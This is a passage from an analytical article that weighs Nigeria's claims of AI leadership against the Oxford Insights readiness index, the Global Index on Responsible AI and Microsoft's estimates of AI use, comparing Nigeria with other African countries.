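| Rwanda | 73.0 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 53.6 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| Egypt | 100.0 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 61.1 | 64.0 |

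Nigeria scores about 80 on both policy capacity and governance. These pillars mostly concern what a government has written down: a national vision for AI, principles, rules and international commitments. Nigeria scores below 48 on each of the other four pillars, which are closer to practice and cover computing and data, online public services, the AI industry and its workforce, and how well a country handles the risks. Its score for public-sector adoption is the lowest of the six countries.

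Even the policy score looks generous. Iida and colleagues count assigning resources to the national vision as part of policy capacity, yet Nigeria's strategy has no budget of its own. They also present the launch of Nigeria's AI Scaling Hub as an example of AI "moving from strategy to reality", but their report came out in January 2026, five months before the Hub formally opened.

South Africa has the opposite profile. It has by far the best infrastructure score of the six countries and the worst score for policy capacity, probably because it has not yet adopted an AI strategy. The OECD listed South Africa's strategy as under development in April 2026, when Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Mauritius and Egypt all had one.

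The rankings therefore depend heavily on how much weight each pillar gets. If all pillars counted equally, Kenya would lead sub-Saharan Africa and South Africa would fall from first to fifth, behind Nigeria. South Africa clearly beats Nigeria only on infrastructure and public-sector adoption, so Oxford Insights must give at least one of those more weight than policy. South Africa, Mauritius, Kenya and Nigeria have such similar scores that the difference between 65th and 70th place means little.

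### 72nd of 188, or 70th of 195?

Nigeria ranks 70th in the corrected version of the Oxford Insights index. Most Nigerian reports put it 72nd, a rank from a December 2025 version that Oxford Insights withdrew because some scores were wrong.

Channels TV's *Nigeria's AI Journey Gains Momentum, Hits Global Top 35 For Policy* (2026) gives the number of countries as both 188 and 195. The new edition covers 195, and the figure of 188 comes from the 2024 edition, as Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* shows by giving Egypt's rank in each year.

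Nigeria rose 31 places, from 103rd in 2023 to 72nd in 2025, according to Balogun, so the rise took two years rather than one. With the corrected rank, the rise is 33 places. The larger number of countries can't explain any of it, since adding countries can only lower a country's rank or leave it unchanged.

The change of method could explain much of Nigeria's rise. Earlier editions of the index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars, the Tashkent Times reported. The 2025 edition addresses a new question, with 69 indicators and a separate pillar for policy capacity, where Nigeria ranks 35th in the world. The shift from public services towards national policy favours Nigeria because public services are its weak point. Other countries also jumped, including China, which went from 23rd to 8th in a year.

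Some of the rise must be real, because Nigeria wrote and published its AI strategy between the two editions. Only rescoring 2023 with the new method would show how much of the rise came from the change in method.

### Responsible AI: first in Africa

The Global Index on Responsible AI is narrower and measures whether a country has the laws, institutions and safeguards to protect people from harmful AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The index's five pillars are inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, work and skills, trust and safety, and AI in public services.

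Nigeria ranks first in Africa with a score of 45.93 out of 100, but sources disagree about which country is second. The communications ministry's statement, reported in ICIR's *Nigeria tops Africa's AI ranking*, puts Egypt second. Ground News' *Africa* puts South Africa second, in 77th place overall with 29.68, about 16 points behind Nigeria.

Nigeria gets much of its credit for documents and programmes. Ground News attributes the ranking to the national strategy and the Three Million Technical Talent programme, and mentions the data protection law's safeguards for children. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* also cites AI literacy, children's rights and the commitments in the strategy. Among the pillars, Nigeria scores highest on trust and safety (63.45) and lowest on public services (23.65).

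The same weak spot appears in the readiness index, which makes the finding more believable. But the two indices may share evidence. *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California, Los Angeles website, lists the responsible-AI index among the sources for an older edition of the readiness index.

In its press release *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center warns that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools that people need. TechCabal adds that most of the new frameworks in poorer countries are non-binding, like Nigeria's strategy.

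### How real is the rise of 42 places?

Nigeria ranked 80th in the 2024 edition, with a score of 7.21. Its score rose to about 46 in 2026, but scores near its old rank rose too. South Africa ranked 77th in 2026 with 29.68, so Nigeria's score would have risen by about 22 points even if it had stayed near 80th place. The remaining 16 or so points account for its rise in the ranking.

Part of that general rise comes from real policymaking. TechCabal reports that countries in the Global South, broadly the world's poorer countries, increased the number of responsible-AI topics in their national frameworks by 83 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in developed economies. But the score that earns roughly 80th place rose fourfold, much more than 83 per cent. The Global Center probably changed its scoring as well, so the ranks are safer to compare than the scores.

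The change in the number of countries covered explains very little of Nigeria's 42-place rise. The first edition included 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to the IDRC, a Canadian funder of the project, and the second has 135. If three countries above Nigeria dropped out and nothing else changed, Nigeria would rise three places.

Nigeria overtook many countries, most likely because it published a strategy and launched programmes while they did less. The result is good evidence of an active ministry, but it shows little about what happens when a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan.

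### How many Nigerians use AI?

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of working-age Nigerians who use AI at 10.1 per cent. Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Niger, Togo and six other West African countries have the same figure, and all twelve countries also shared a single figure in each half of 2025.

Nigeria and eleven other West African countries have the same estimated rate of generative AI use among working-age adults, 10.1 per cent. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft gives a regional average to countries where it has too little data. Nigeria seems to be one of them, although it has more than half of the twelve countries' people. Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and the Gambia, the three West African countries with figures of their own, are all above 10.1 per cent, so the shared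 figure can't be a simple average of those three. It may depend heavily on whatever Nigerian data Microsoft has, or hardly at all.

This also matters for the IMF's estimate of Nigeria's gain, which uses Microsoft's adoption data. Even if Schindler and colleagues used national rates wherever they could, they had no separate rate for Nigeria.

For countries with enough data, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) multiplies three numbers:

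share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

Suppose 30 per cent of a country's Microsoft users visit AI sites, 10 per cent of its people have a desktop device, and the scaling factor for phones is 3. The estimate is 0.30 × 0.10 × 3 = 9 per cent. If the right factor were 6, the estimate would be 18 per cent. The count also treats a single visit to one of 19 AI tools the same as daily use.

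Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely with the method used. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts Microsoft's figure of 8.7 per cent with a report in which 97.5 per cent of online Kenyan adults had used an AI tool in the past month. The report's surveys cover only people who are online, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Both figures could be right only if about one in eleven working-age Kenyans were online, and far more are. People who answer online surveys probably use the internet more than most, and they may count AI features inside other apps. Microsoft may also be missing a lot of phone use. Given these uncertainties, Nigeria's small lead over Kenya in the table is not evidence that AI use is higher in Nigeria.

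South Africa's rate, at 23.1 per cent, is more than double Nigeria's, and the gap grew from 10.6 percentage points in early 2025 to 13 points in early 2026. An error in the phone adjustment would have to be very large, and much worse for Nigeria than for South Africa, to put Nigeria ahead.

AI use also has little to do with policy scores. Rwanda has the highest governance score of the six countries and the lowest rate of AI use in Microsoft's table, while South Africa has the lowest score for policy capacity and the highest rate of use. People start using chatbots when they have a device, a connection and a reason to use them, and a government strategy changes these conditions slowly, if at all.

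The shared West African figure rose by 1.4 points in just under a year. At that pace, Nigeria would need almost two decades to reach the 40 per cent assumed in the IMF's high-adoption scenario, although new technologies often spread faster once they catch on. In a newer edition of Microsoft's report, average use across the Global South rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

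### Totals and shares

Nigeria compares much better on its total number of AI users. It has roughly 130 million people of working age, so a usage rate of 10.1 per cent would mean about 13 million users. The same calculation gives about 11 million in Egypt, 10 million in South Africa, 3 million in Kenya and 600,000 in Rwanda. Nigeria may well have more AI users than any other African country, even though a smaller share of its people use AI than in South Africa or Egypt. But if Nigeria's true rate were 8 per cent, it would have a little over 10 million users, about as many as Egypt and South Africa.

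A company deciding where to sell a chatbot subscription will care about the total, but the share is a better guide for a government asking whether ordinary people benefit.

Data centres follow the same pattern: Nigeria has a few more than Kenya, but Kenya has about three times as many for each person.

Population matters less in the two government indices, because a strategy or a data protection law counts once regardless of how many people live under it. A big country may find it easier to pay for the officials who write them, but Mauritius, which is much smaller than Nigeria, ranks three places above it on readiness.

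### Money for start-ups

Investment figures rarely separate AI companies from other start-ups. Iida and colleagues cite a total of 638 million dollars raised by start-ups in Kenya in 2024, nearly 29 per cent of the money raised across Africa. This total includes all start-ups, so it can't be compared with NCAIR's figure of more than 270 million dollars of venture capital for Nigerian AI firms.

The IMF paper puts the combined funding share of Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa at about 84 per cent. If both sources count funding in a similar way, subtracting Kenya's share leaves about 55 per cent, or 1.2 billion dollars, for the other three. Even if Nigeria had received all of it, that would be about 5 dollars per Nigerian, compared with about 11 per Kenyan, so Nigeria is well behind Kenya in funding per person. This may not be true of AI firms alone, because a few large deals in payments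 or solar power can dominate a country's total.

### Which claims of leadership hold?

Nigeria ranks first in Africa on the responsible-AI index. On government readiness, it ranks fourth in sub-Saharan Africa and fifth on the continent, so any description of Nigeria as "first in Africa" should name the responsible-AI index.

In the readiness index, Nigeria has the highest score in sub-Saharan Africa for policy capacity and for development and diffusion, the pillar that covers the AI industry and its skilled workers. These are stronger claims than the ministry usually makes. Egypt scores higher on both, and Nigeria's regional lead in development and diffusion is small, at 39.5 against 38.7 for Ethiopia and 38.5 for Mauritius.

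Nigeria plausibly has the most AI users in Africa, but that claim relies on an average taken from elsewhere. It does not lead in the share of people using AI, according to Microsoft's figures, and it trails all five of the other countries compared here in government use of AI. South Africa has the strongest claim to lead in infrastructure and everyday use, and Kenya in preparing for AI's risks, where it ranks 18th in the world.
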